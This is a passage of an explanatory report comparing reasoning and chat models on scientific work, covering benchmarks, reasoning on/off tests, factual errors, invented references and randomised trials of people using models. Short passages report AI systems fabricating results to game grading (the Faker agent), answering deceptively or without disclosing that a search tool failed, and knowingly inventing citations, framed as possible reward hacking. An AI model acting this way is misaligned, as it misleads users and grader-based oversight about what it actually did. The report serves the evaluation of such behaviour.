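The plain Qwen model scored 47.2% when given R1's facts, more than its reasoning-trained version scored without them. Llama showed the same pattern. Li and colleagues conclude that finding the relevant knowledge is a major bottleneck, which seems to support IsoSci.

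But the right-hand column is also evidence against IsoSci's explanation. If reasoning training only helped models recall the right facts, giving both versions those facts should have closed most of the gap between them. Instead the gap stayed about the same, going from 6.6 to 7.3 points for Qwen and from 10.3 to 11.1 for Llama. The reasoning-trained models seem to have been better at using the facts as well.

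R1's facts may also have conveyed some of its reasoning, because R1 had already chosen which facts mattered, and that choice is a large part of solving a science problem. Li and colleagues checked facts from 300 of the chains of thought and found none that revealed part of the answer. But a student who is given the four relevant formulas still has an easier problem than one who has to choose them from a textbook.

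A further experiment suggests that reasoning does help with this choice. Li and colleagues trained one version of each model only on mathematics, then took the facts from its reasoning about science questions and gave them to the original model. For Qwen, these facts raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, from 59.0% to 63.7%. The original model already contained most of the facts, since it answered direct questions about them roughly as well as the mathematics-trained version did. The training had therefore probably made existing knowledge easier to retrieve.

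The amount of reasoning matters for only some science questions. Li and colleagues ran commercial models at low and high reasoning effort on questions from ten science benchmarks. High effort raised o3-mini's score by 6.8 points and GPT-5's by 3.0, but a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro gained less than half a point with more than ten times the reasoning budget. The gains were larger on questions that involved mathematics.

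The researchers then selected the questions that o3-mini or o4-mini had failed at low effort and solved at high effort, about 8% of the total. GPT-5 gained 12.2 points from high effort on these questions. Some must have been selected by luck, but luck in the smaller models' answers can't explain why GPT-5 gained more on them. The average gain over a whole benchmark can therefore be close to zero even when reasoning matters a great deal for 8% of the questions.

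### A chemistry model trained without its thoughts

ether0 is a reasoning model for chemistry from the research organisation FutureHouse, which built it on Mistral's 24-billion-parameter chat model. It writes its reasoning in English and gives most of its answers as molecules, in a text notation called SMILES. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, trained a second version on the same examples with the reasoning steps removed, so that it learned to go straight from the question to the answer.

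The model did better on most tasks with reasoning switched on. The gain was large when it had to propose a molecule with a given chemical formula, whether or not the molecule also had to contain certain groups of atoms. The gain was smaller when it had to predict the product of a reaction or turn a chemical name into a structure. Reasoning brought no clear benefit when the model had to change a molecule's solubility or complete a partly written molecule.

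The difference may arise because a model that has to match a formula can use its chain of thought to propose a molecule, count its atoms and correct the proposal before answering. Completing a partly written molecule gives it less to check, since many completions are acceptable. Narayanan and colleagues found that behaviors such as verifying and backtracking became more common during training on the formula tasks but changed little on the solubility and completion tasks.

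This comparison isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing o1 with GPT-4o does, because the two versions share a starting model and a set of training examples. It may understate the value of reasoning, since the version without reasoning also learned from correct answers that earlier reasoning models had found. The tasks are also closer to research than IsoSci's, because chemists need to predict reactions and design molecules. But ether0 was trained on these kinds of task, and Narayanan and colleagues don't expect it to do well on others.

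### When "off" still means some reasoning

On/off comparisons assume that the off setting stops the model from reasoning. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested this on six models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. They had GPT-5.5 judge whether the text each model wrote before its final answer contained a step of inference, such as a calculation. Restating the question didn't count. Five people labelled a sample of the responses and agreed with GPT-5.5 on 98.8% of them.

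The table shows the percentage of responses with visible reasoning. For the right-hand column, the prompt also included an instruction to give the final answer without any reasoning.

| Answer format | Reasoning off | Off, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| Multiple choice | 45.6 | 5.4 |
| Open-ended (mathematics) | 99.7 | 62.0 |

With reasoning off, the models nearly always answered yes-or-no questions directly, but they nearly always wrote out their working on open-ended problems. On those problems, the setting removed the separate reasoning phase but left an ordinary chain of thought in the answer. Reasoning couldn't be switched off completely in Google's Gemini 3 Flash, because its lowest setting was "minimal".

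For the five models whose reasoning could be switched fully off, an instruction to answer directly lowered average accuracy on the open-ended problems by about 15 points, even though many responses still contained reasoning. Lei and colleagues also started four models' responses with "The answer is", so that an answer had to come next. Accuracy on the open-ended problems fell from 83.8% to 32.8%, though part of that drop may come from forcing the models into an unfamiliar format. Still, a small on/off difference on such problems doesn't mean that reasoning contributes little, because the model may be reasoning in both conditions.

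The same problem probably affects the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Its general-purpose scaffold had the agent make a plan every four steps, whatever the reasoning setting. In one web-browsing scaffold, the model assessed its last action and wrote down its next goal before each new action. These agents still wrote out a good deal of thought with reasoning "off".

Wang and colleagues estimated how much an on/off comparison can miss by training three versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 80,000 mathematics examples each. The version trained only on solutions with long reasoning scored 86.7% on MATH500, a set of competition problems. The version trained only on short solutions scored 53.1%. The third version was trained on a mixture and learned to switch between the two styles. It scored 86.1% with reasoning on and 77.4% with it off.

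Testing the third, switchable version with reasoning on and off would suggest that reasoning adds 8.7 points. The two separately trained versions differ by 33.6 points, almost four times as much. With reasoning off, the switchable version still wrote about 3,000 tokens per problem, compared with 430 for the version trained on short solutions, and its answers often included words such as "wait" and "hmm".

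The same off setting suppressed reasoning much better on the harder AIME problems. The switchable version wrote only about 850 tokens per problem, and its accuracy was 5.0%, compared with 29.3% with reasoning on. Because the switch can work on one benchmark and fail on another, testers have to read the answers, or at least count the tokens, on the tasks they are using.

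## From literature search to whole projects

Most of the on/off comparisons used short problems or programming tasks. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), built at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), tested chat models and reasoning models on a wider range of research work. It has more than 2,400 problems in 11 benchmarks, which cover literature, code, data analysis and small but complete projects.

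### Shared tools, date limits and recorded costs

When a new model finds more papers than an old one, the reason may be a better search engine. AstaBench controls for this by providing standard tools for searching one large collection of papers and for running Python in a notebook. Developers can still enter agents that use other tools, but the leaderboard labels them.

The search functions also leave out recent papers. For PaperFindingBench, in which agents look for papers that match a request, the functions return nothing from June 2025 or later, so an agent tested in 2026 searches the same literature as one tested in 2025. The date limit doesn't affect what a model learned in training, so contamination is still possible.

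An agent can also raise its score by spending more, for example by making repeated attempts and taking a majority vote. AstaBench records the tokens each agent uses and converts them to dollars with a fixed price list, so later price cuts don't make newer agents look more efficient.

### GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5 in the same agent

Bragg and colleagues ran many models in ReAct, a very simple agent. It gives the model the task and the tools, runs whichever tool the model calls, adds the result to the conversation and repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches 100 steps. According to Ai2's post announcing the benchmark, *AstaBench* (2025), general-purpose agents like this one ran at medium reasoning effort.

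The table gives the scores in percent. GPT-4.1 is a chat model that OpenAI released in the same week as o3.

| Benchmark and task | Problems | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperFindingBench: find papers that match a request | 267 | 12.9 | 16.5 | 19.3 | 26.4 |
| LitQA2 search: find the paper that answers a biology question | 75 | 66.7 | 65.3 | 57.3 | 82.7 |
| LitQA2: answer the question | 75 | 22.7 | 77.3 | 80.0 | 82.7 |
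| ScholarQA-CS2: write a report with citations | 100 | 53.3 | 70.1 | 66.4 | 79.8 |
| ArxivDIGESTables: compare papers in a table | 100 | 16.3 | 27.5 | 32.9 | 29.4 |
| SUPER-Expert: run poorly documented research code | 45 | 5.9 | 11.2 | 16.3 | 41.1 |
| CORE-Bench-Hard: reproduce a paper's results from its code | 37 | 5.4 | 18.9 | 56.8 | 45.9 |
| DS-1000: complete short data-science programs | 900 | 43.7 | 67.0 | 74.9 | 78.0 |
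| DiscoveryBench: find a relationship in data | 239 | 13.2 | 30.5 | 33.7 | 30.5 |
| E2E-Bench: carry out a small project | 40 | 1.6 | 19.3 | 34.9 | 30.0 |
| E2E-Bench-Hard: carry out a harder project | 40 | 1.4 | 14.8 | 21.0 | 42.1 |

o3 beat GPT-4o on ten of the 11 benchmarks, often by a wide margin. A scientist who moved from GPT-4o to o3 could expect better results on most of these tasks, even with the same search engine.

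However, much of that improvement didn't require a reasoning model. AstaBench's overall score, which weights its four areas of research equally, is 16.2% for GPT-4o, 31.6% for GPT-4.1 and 39.4% for o3. GPT-4.1 has no trained reasoning phase, yet its score is about two thirds of the way from GPT-4o's to o3's.

The rest of o3's lead came mainly from code and whole projects. o3 and GPT-4.1 were almost level on literature (46.8% and 46.4%), but o3 led by 17 points on code and 11 on projects. The largest difference was on CORE-Bench-Hard, where o3 reproduced 21 of 37 papers and GPT-4.1 reproduced seven. o3's lead over GPT-4.1 is better evidence that reasoning helps than its lead over GPT-4o, because o3 and GPT-4.1 are the same age, but it can't replace a comparison of the same model with reasoning on and off.

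On the projects, o3 also cost half as much as GPT-4.1 (about $0.07 per problem instead of $0.14), but on code it cost twice as much. Bragg and colleagues noticed that some models with low prices per token ended up costing more because they took extra steps or got stuck in loops.

Bragg and colleagues write that GPT-5 gained 0 to 5 points over o3 on most benchmarks and far more on four. Their tables show the four large gains, of 13 to 25 points, on LitQA2 search, ScholarQA-CS2, SUPER-Expert and E2E-Bench-Hard. But of the other seven benchmarks, GPT-5 scored lower than o3 on four, gained 3 points on two, and gained 7 on PaperFindingBench.

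The four losses could all be due to chance. On CORE-Bench-Hard, for example, GPT-5 reproduced four fewer papers than o3, but each score has a 95% interval of about ±16 points. The four large gains and the gain on PaperFindingBench are bigger than their combined margins of error. Bragg and colleagues calculated these margins from the variation between problems, so the margins account for the choice of problems, unlike the error bars in several of the earlier agent tests.

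### Did the model or the scaffold improve the data analysis?

DiscoveryBench gives an agent one or more datasets and a question, such as how urban land use affected the spread of introduced plants in Catalonia. The agent has to analyse the data and state a conclusion. A language model then marks this conclusion against the published one on context, variables and the relationship between the variables. The score is the product of the three marks, so an answer that earned 0.7 for each would score only 0.34. Low scores therefore don't mean that the answers were mostly wrong.

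Ai2 also has a specialised agent for this work, DataVoyager, which divides tasks between planning, programming and analysis roles. The table compares DataVoyager with the simple agent. The margins are 95% intervals.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent | 13.2 ± 3.7 | 30.5 ± 5.1 | 33.7 ± 5.1 | 30.5 ± 4.8 |
| DataVoyager | not tested | 29.9 ± 5.0 | 31.1 ± 5.0 | 29.6 ± 4.9 |

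DataVoyager with o3 scored 31.1%, against 13.2% for the simple agent with GPT-4o, but neither reasoning nor DataVoyager's specialised scaffold is likely to explain the difference. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1, also a chat model, raised the simple agent's score by 17 points. With GPT-4.1, DataVoyager did no better than the simple agent and cost about six times as much.

Reasoning may still help with data analysis. DataVoyager scored 1.2 points higher with o3 than with GPT-4.1. The margin of error on that difference is √(5.0² + 5.0²), or about 7 points, so o3 could be anywhere from 6 points worse to 8 points better. A paired comparison would narrow that range. With GPT-5, DataVoyager's score fell from 29.6% to 27.0% when reasoning effort was turned down to "minimal", which is also well within the margin of error.

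Scaffolds may still matter. Nobody ran DataVoyager with GPT-4o doing the analysis, and the scaffold might have helped a weaker model more. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.9% on DiscoveryBench in the simple agent and 24.7% in Smolagents Coder, a scaffold in which the model calls its tools by writing Python.

The scaffold can also change how models compare. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, GPT-5 led GPT-4.1 by 12.4 points overall in the simple agent but by only 4.7 in Smolagents Coder. Switching from the simple agent to Smolagents Coder lowered GPT-5's score on SUPER-Expert from 41.1% to 3.6% but raised its score on E2E-Bench from 30.0% to 62.8%. Bragg and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have tuned GPT-5 for agents like ReAct. If so, a comparison can be biased even when every model uses the same scaffold.

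### How errors compound over a whole project

Each E2E-Bench task requires a complete piece of research on language models, such as testing whether prompts that work well on large models also help small ones. The agent must design the details, write and run the code, analyse the results and submit a report. Because the instructions describe the experiment closely, the tasks hardly test whether a model can choose a good question.

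A language model grades each project against a list of required steps, and the main score is the average share completed. The best agents in 2025 completed about 70% of the steps. If a project has ten steps and each succeeds 70% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of completing them all is

0.7¹⁰ = 0.028, or about 3%.

In practice, Ai2's two specialised project agents completed every required step on between 0% and 5% of the tasks.

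By the same arithmetic, a reasoning model that is only slightly more reliable at each step can be much more useful to someone who wants to hand over a whole project. At 90% success per step, an agent would complete 35% of ten-step projects, and at 95% it would complete 60%. At lower success rates, the share of completed projects is a poor way to compare models. Agents with 70% and 80% success per step would be expected to finish about one and four of 40 ten-step projects, a difference that could easily be luck.

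The formula is a simplification, because steps are not independent and agents can correct their errors. If an agent can't load a required model, for example, it may fail several requirements at once. But the formula was fairly accurate in a more recent test. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* that their agent met 82.1% of the requirements, which averaged 12.7 per project. The formula predicts that the agent would complete about 8% of the 40 projects, or about three, and it completed four.

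Another weakness of the average score is that an agent can raise it without doing any research. Bragg and colleagues built an agent called Faker, which has GPT-4.1 invent a report, code and results. Faker scored 39.2% on E2E-Bench, higher than the simple agent with o3 (34.9%) or GPT-5 (30.0%), although it never satisfied every requirement of a project. Scores in this range are poor evidence that an agent did any research, so o3's lead over the chat models on whole projects deserves less weight than its lead on CORE-Bench-Hard, where a program checks the answers. Similarly, the grading of the written reports in ScholarQA-CS2 doesn't check that the cited papers exist.

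### The leaderboards in late 2026

Scores on AstaBench have risen a lot since 2025. On E2E-Bench-Hard, the simple agent scored 42.1% with GPT-5 in 2025, at $0.58 per project. As of September 2026, the same agent scored 65.5% with Claude Opus 4.7, at $11.45 per project, so changing the model raised the score by 23.4 points but cost about twenty times as much. Li and colleagues' agent, running a DeepSeek model, scored 81.6% at $15.21 per project.

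Performance on literature search has depended more on the scaffold, the search procedure built around the model. *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (Borthwick, 2026) reports that the simple agent's best score on PaperFindingBench in November was 37.4%, using Opus 4.7 at $3.38 per query. Ai2's specialised Paper Finder had already scored 39.7% in 2025 for about six cents per query, using two chat models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The difference in scores is small enough to be chance, but the simple agent cost more than fifty times as much. For this task, a well-designed search procedure made up for the lack of a reasoning model.

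Borthwick's own agent leads the benchmark with 50.1% at $0.23. A program wrote it by repeatedly revising and testing candidate agents, which could divide the work between several models. When Borthwick restricted the program to one model under the same cost limit, the agent built on the small GPT-5.4-mini scored 49.3% and the one built on the stronger GPT-5.4 scored 45.9%. Within that limit, the smaller model could assess up to 930 papers per query and the larger one 212. With 267 queries, the difference in scores may be luck, but there is no evidence that the stronger model was better value for money.

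Data analysis with newer models is still far from reliable. On a leaderboard from the company Edison Scientific, agents rebuild the analyses of published computational biology papers from the raw data. Gemini 4 Argon scores 52.3% at an average cost of $59, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 51.5% at $65, and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 50.2% at $42.

Unlike the benchmarks above, *Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, October 2026) tests experiment design in which the agent must decide what to measure next. Its six tasks are built around real measurements from biology, chemistry and materials science. In one, the agent looks for good conditions for a chemical reaction. It can order 48 measurements in each of four rounds, choosing from 2,764 possibilities, and sees the results of each round before ordering the next. To pass, it must find enough good conditions and deliver a program that ranks untested ones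 well.

GPT-6 Astra passed 13 of 18 trials (72%) at $14.63 per success, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 (67%) at $14.41. A one-trial difference is no evidence that either model is better, and each ran in its own company's scaffold. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, passed only five trials but cost $1.38 per success.

These newer results compare reasoning models only with one another. Wen and Liu didn't test a chat model like GPT-4o, so their results don't show how much reasoning helps with choosing experiments.

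Their separate pass marks do show that models of similar overall strength can fail in different ways. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked untested options well enough in 11 of 18 trials but found enough good ones in only five. In a task about enzymes that cut DNA or RNA, it found 195 successful designs, more than the 190 required, but many were near-copies, so they covered only 142 distinct families instead of the required 175. GPT-5.6 Luna, by contrast, found enough good options in 11 trials but ranked the untested ones well enough in only six.

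## Finding, citing and judging sources

The benefit of reasoning is less obvious for stating facts with real sources than for any other part of research. On AstaBench's literature tasks, o3 scored almost the same as the chat model GPT-4.1. A model can check a calculation by reasoning at length, but it can't establish that a paper exists unless it remembers the paper or can search for it. Reasoning might still help a model judge the sources it has been given, because a study's own numbers sometimes reveal a flaw.

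### Judging sources that disagree

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested this with simulated workplace chats. In each chat, four sources estimate the same quantity (a company's customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign, or the prevalence of a disease), and the model has to give its own estimate. One source, an analyst, presents an estimate in one of six ways, including a bare number, a sound method with plausible statistics, the same method with impossible statistics, and misapplied jargon. The number of other sources that agree with the analyst varies from zero to three.

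In the retention scenario, the analyst estimates from 2,400 accounts that the company keeps 75% of its customers. The plausible version gives a 95% confidence interval of 72–78%, and the impossible version gives 74.97–75.03%. With 2,400 accounts, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25/2,400), or 0.88 points, so the interval should be about 3.5 points wide. An interval 0.06 points wide would need about eight million accounts.

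The researchers measured how far the analyst pulled the model's estimate away from the other sources:

weight = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (analyst's estimate − average of the others)

If the analyst says 75%, the others average 46% and the model's answer is 66%, the weight is 20/29, or 0.69. A weight of 0 means the analyst's number had no effect on the model's answer, and 1 means the model's answer was the same as the analyst's.

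Pradhan and Goley ran Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off. When nobody agreed with the analyst, every model in both modes gave impossible statistics a weight within 0.03 of the weight it gave valid ones. However, other figures in the paper imply a gap of 0.08 for Sonnet 4.5. Each average covers about 1,900 trials.

Presentation mattered far more. Replacing a bare number with a sound method and valid statistics raised the analyst's weight by 0.50 for Opus 4.5 with reasoning on and by 0.48 with it off. For Qwen3-32B, the increases were 0.24 and 0.11. Reasoning therefore made three of the four models somewhat more responsive to professional presentation, but on average no better at discounting impossible numbers.

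When six models, including these four, reviewed the analyst's claim on its own, each identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. However, they also criticised every valid claim. In the chats, Sonnet 4.5 questioned the impossible interval in its chain of thought in 29% of trials, but still endorsed the analyst in about half of those.

The average over the three scenarios obscures the fact that the flaw is harder to spot in some than in others. In the advertising scenario, the impossible statistic is a p-value too small for an experiment with only 14 regions. No model spotted it more than 23% of the time even in isolation, and a model can't discount a flaw it doesn't recognise. The flaw in the retention scenario is easier to see, and some models did discount it. When asked which source it would rely on most, Opus 4.5 chose the analyst in 98% of trials with the plausible interval,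 94% with no interval and 52% with the impossible one. The comparison of reasoning on and off pools all three scenarios, so it could have missed a benefit that appeared only in the retention scenario.

When told to check the statistics, most of the models reduced the weight they gave to valid and impossible ones by similar amounts, which Pradhan and Goley call "blanket skepticism". That description fits Opus 4.5 less well, since the weight it gave fell by 0.24 for impossible statistics and by only 0.05 for valid ones.

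Citations can mislead models too. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) reports that attaching a citation, real or invented, to a claim raised the average rate of false output in all seven models tested.

These findings are a warning for systematic reviews, in which researchers screen papers against fixed criteria, extract the results and assess each study's quality before combining them. A model that assesses one study at a time may catch impossible numbers that it would miss when combining many. But if it also flags every sound study, a person still has to sort the real problems from the false alarms. The evidence is indirect, because a two-sentence chat message contains much less to check than a full paper.

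### Why a model can be right and wrong more often

In April 2025, OpenAI published o3's system card, which reports the model's safety tests. The card includes results on PersonQA, a set of questions about people that can be answered from public information. o3 gave more correct answers than o1, but also about twice as many false ones. The table combines these results with those in OpenAI's card for o1. The last column gives the remaining share, assuming that the other two columns are shares of all questions.

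| PersonQA, % of questions | Right | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| o1-preview | 55 | 23 | 22 |
| o1, December 2024 | 55 | 20 | 25 |
| o1, April 2025 | 47 | 16 | 37 |
| o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 |

OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes both more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones. In the April results, o3 attempted about 29 more questions per hundred than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong.

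Whether that is an improvement depends on how much errors matter. With no penalty for false answers, as in most exams, o3 scores 12 points higher than o1. If each false answer cancels out a right one, o1 scores higher, by 31 to 26. The two models tie when the penalty for an error is 12/17, or about 0.7, of the credit for a right answer. A researcher who checks every claim anyway might prefer o3, but one who will put the answers straight into a paper should prefer o1.

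o3's answers were also less reliable one by one. About 36% of the answers it gave were false, compared with 25% of o1's.

None of this shows that reasoning causes false claims, since o1-preview and o1 are also reasoning models and both made fewer false claims than GPT-4o. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, the rate of false answers was 61% for GPT-4o, 44% for o1-preview and 51% for o3.

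Changing how much a single model reasons often changes how many questions it tries to answer. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), 95% of the new false claims that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b made on SimpleQA at higher reasoning effort were on questions it had previously left unanswered. Grok-3 mini stopped giving some of its false answers at higher effort, but in 93% of those cases it declined to answer instead of answering correctly.

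Willingness to answer can't explain every result. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) compared two reasoning models with chat models on six tests that require long factual answers. QwQ-32B wrote more detailed answers than Qwen2.5-32B, but only 38.3% of its claims were correct, compared with 51.4% for Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek R1 also made more false claims than V3, even though its answers were less detailed.

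How developers train a model seems to affect its accuracy more than how long it reasons. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that models became more accurate on factual questions when developers fine-tuned them on worked reasoning and then used reinforcement learning. With only one of those stages, they became less accurate than the chat models they were built on. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models with questions about things that don't exist, also reports more false answers from reasoning models than from chat models. Yet gpt-oss-20b gave fewer false answers at medium reasoning effort than at low effort, which is hard to explain if longer reasoning causes false answers.

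### Factual errors in 2026

Newer models make fewer errors, though progress hasn't been steady. According to OpenAI figures reported by Aigazine, 7.3% of GPT-5 Thinking's replies had at least one major factual error, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Claimer's *Public evidence library* reports OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 Instant, a model built for speed, made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about medicine, law and finance.

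For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reran conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the improvement was largest at very low reasoning settings, so longer reasoning is unlikely to be the main cause. OpenAI ran these tests on its own models, and it revised several of Astra's other published scores after launch (Forlini, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, 2026).

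*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), an outside test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, shows the trade-off between answering and abstaining more clearly. Its index subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the test, reported that when it came out, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

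Claude Fable 5.1 now answers 67% of the questions correctly, the highest share of any model. Its index of 43 implies that it gets about 24% wrong and leaves about 9% without a full answer. GPT-6 Astra gives fewer right answers but has a slightly higher index, 44, so it must give fewer wrong ones.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of a model's non-correct responses that are wrong answers. The figures above would put Fable 5.1's rate at about 73%. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model running without reasoning, has the lowest rate, 1%. That doesn't make it useful for reference work, because a low hallucination rate means little without the share of questions the model gets right.

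### Invented references

Chat models began inventing fewer references before reasoning models existed. In an early study by Walters and Wilder, described in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote short literature reviews on 42 topics. The reviews contained 636 references in total, and 55% of those from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were entirely invented.

Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, measured the effect of reasoning on invented references more directly. Niimi asked GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash to name ten famous journal articles on each of 25 computer-science topics, with reasoning on and with it off (or at "minimal" for Gemini). The models had no web search, and the prompt required them to fill in every field, so they couldn't leave a reference out. Twenty students then looked up the references on Google Scholar.

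The request was a trap because the best-known work on many of these topics appeared at conferences, not in journals. The table gives the percentage of the 250 references in each condition.

| | GPT-5.2, off | GPT-5.2, on | Gemini, minimal | Gemini, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, but not a journal article | 74.8 | 13.2 | 66.0 | 26.0 |
| Real, but falsely presented as a journal article | 4.8 | 10.8 | 6.8 | 12.8 |
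| Invented | 8.0 | 10.8 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| None of these errors | 12.4 | 65.2 | 21.2 | 49.2 |

With reasoning turned on, both models invented more references and cited more conference papers as journal articles. In one case, a model attributed a well-known conference paper to an IEEE journal and made up the volume, issue and page numbers. This kind of error is harder to catch than an invented paper because a quick search for the title finds a real paper.

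Niimi concludes that reasoning replaces honest rule-breaking with distortions that are hard to detect. The last row, which is derived from the other three, suggests a more favourable reading. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 produced about five times as many references that met the request, and Gemini more than twice as many, though some of these had smaller errors, such as a wrong page number. Reasoning would have helped a user who wanted journal articles and checked every reference, but it would have left a user who checked nothing with more false references.

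The increase in wholly invented references is also less certain than the increase in obedience. GPT-5.2 invented 20 with reasoning off and 27 with it on, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini's increase, from 15 to 30, is statistically significant if the references are independent, but they may not be, because each model produced them in batches of ten.

A model may even recognise that it is inventing a reference. For its o1 system card, OpenAI used an automatic monitor to examine the chains of thought behind 102,443 o1-preview responses, and found 43 in which the model seemed to know that it was making something up. This mostly happened when a user asked for references that the model couldn't check without internet access. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) suggests that this may happen because training rewards answers that look well supported, and an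 invented citation looks as good as a real one to a grader who doesn't check it.

### Reasoning or web search?

Walters and Wilder tested models without web search, as did Niimi. Most researchers now use products that can search the web, so a newer product's better references may come from its search engine. Separating the effects of search and reasoning requires running the same model with reasoning on and off, both with and without search.

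OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes part of such a comparison. On SimpleQA without web access, the results were:

| % of questions | Right | False |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (chat) | 44 | 52 |
| GPT-5's fast model | 46 | 47 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 54 | 46 |
| GPT-5's reasoning model | 55 | 40 |

The reasoning models did better than the faster ones even without search, though reasoning isn't the only difference between them. Even the best reasoning model gave false answers to 40% of the questions, and reasoning doesn't supply facts that a model never learned.

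On prompts that ask for longer factual answers, GPT-5's reasoning model made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, whether or not the models could browse. OpenAI had specifically trained GPT-5 to make fewer false claims when it relied on its own knowledge, which probably explains the improvement. Neither search nor the presence of reasoning can explain it, because the improvement held without browsing and both models reason.

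Models that rely on search can also mislead users when the search tool fails. When OpenAI gave models browsing tools that didn't work, o3 responded deceptively in 61% of cases, for example by inventing information, and GPT-5's reasoning model did so in 11%. In a similar test in 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as GPT-6 Astra to respond without disclosing that its search tool was unavailable.

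Training models with search tools may encourage them to invent references when those tools are unavailable. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared four pairs of older and newer open-weight models on research-level mathematics without internet access. The newer models cited far more references, and in every pair the newer model invented more per answer. The share of references that were invented rose from 10.2% to 20.1% between DeepSeek R1 and V4-Pro, but fell from 22.2% to 14.7% between the two largest Qwen models. The researchers suspect that the newer models learned to cite while using search tools and continued to do so without them. If so, a model that gives excellent references with search could be a worse source than its predecessor when neither can search.

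## Randomised trials of people working with the models

Most of the tests so far scored what a model produced on its own, which can be very different from what people achieve with its help.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave ten medical scenarios to three chat models, including GPT-4o. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to tackle the scenarios with one of these models or with whatever they would normally use at home. People using a model identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, less often than the other group.

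In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out part of the scenario. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 66% of its conversations with users, compared with 95% when it was given the full scenario, and users didn't always include its suggestions in their final answers. A scientist would probably describe a problem in their own field better than these users did, but would still have to describe it and recognise the right answer.

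### What random assignment adds

In a randomised trial, researchers assign tools to scientists at random. The groups then differ systematically only in the tool, and the researchers can calculate how large a difference chance alone would produce. Without random assignment, the scientists who choose to use a new model may be more skilled or have easier problems than those who don't, so a difference in their results might not come from the model.

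*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that AI trials can still go wrong if people in the no-AI group use AI anyway, or if a developer updates the model during the trial. It also recommends a p-value threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05.

### Law students with o1-preview

One randomised trial did include o1-preview. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, compared it with no AI and with Vincent AI, a legal research tool from the company vLex. Vincent looks up legal sources, passes them to a language model and supplies ready-made prompts. The language model was GPT-4o, according to the AEA RCT Registry entry *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024). The students' tasks were legal rather than scientific, but like much research they involved analysing documents,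 applying sources to a problem and writing up the result.

The trial ran in October and early November 2024. *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* (Needham, 2025) reports that 127 students from the universities of Minnesota and Michigan completed six tasks, such as writing a legal memo or analysing a complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit). Each student did two tasks with o1-preview, two with Vincent and two without AI, so a few unusually able students couldn't skew the results much towards one tool. A computer sorted the students into three groups, which used the tools on different tasks, so only about 42 students worked under each condition on any single task.

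Law professors graded the work from 1 to 7 on accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism. The grading was probably blind, since a passage from the paper quoted in vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025) calls a separate reading of the students' work an "unblinded qualitative review". In that reading, the work done with AI was generally more polished and had fewer typos, so blind graders might still have guessed which students had used it.

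The table compares each tool with no AI. The percentages come from the 2025 draft, as reported in LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025).

| | o1-preview | Vincent |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, on four of the six tasks | +10 to +28% | +8 to +15% |
| Time, on five of the six tasks | −12 to −28% | −14 to −37% |
| Productivity, on five of the six tasks | +34 to +140% | +38 to +115% |
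| Hallucinations in total (4 without AI) | 11 | 3 |

The published version gives productivity gains of 50% to 130%. Both ranges look too high given the quality and time figures. The registry entry defines productivity as the overall quality grade divided by the minutes spent. Even if o1-preview's largest quality gain and largest time saving had come on the same task, productivity would have risen by only 1.28/0.72 − 1, or 78%.

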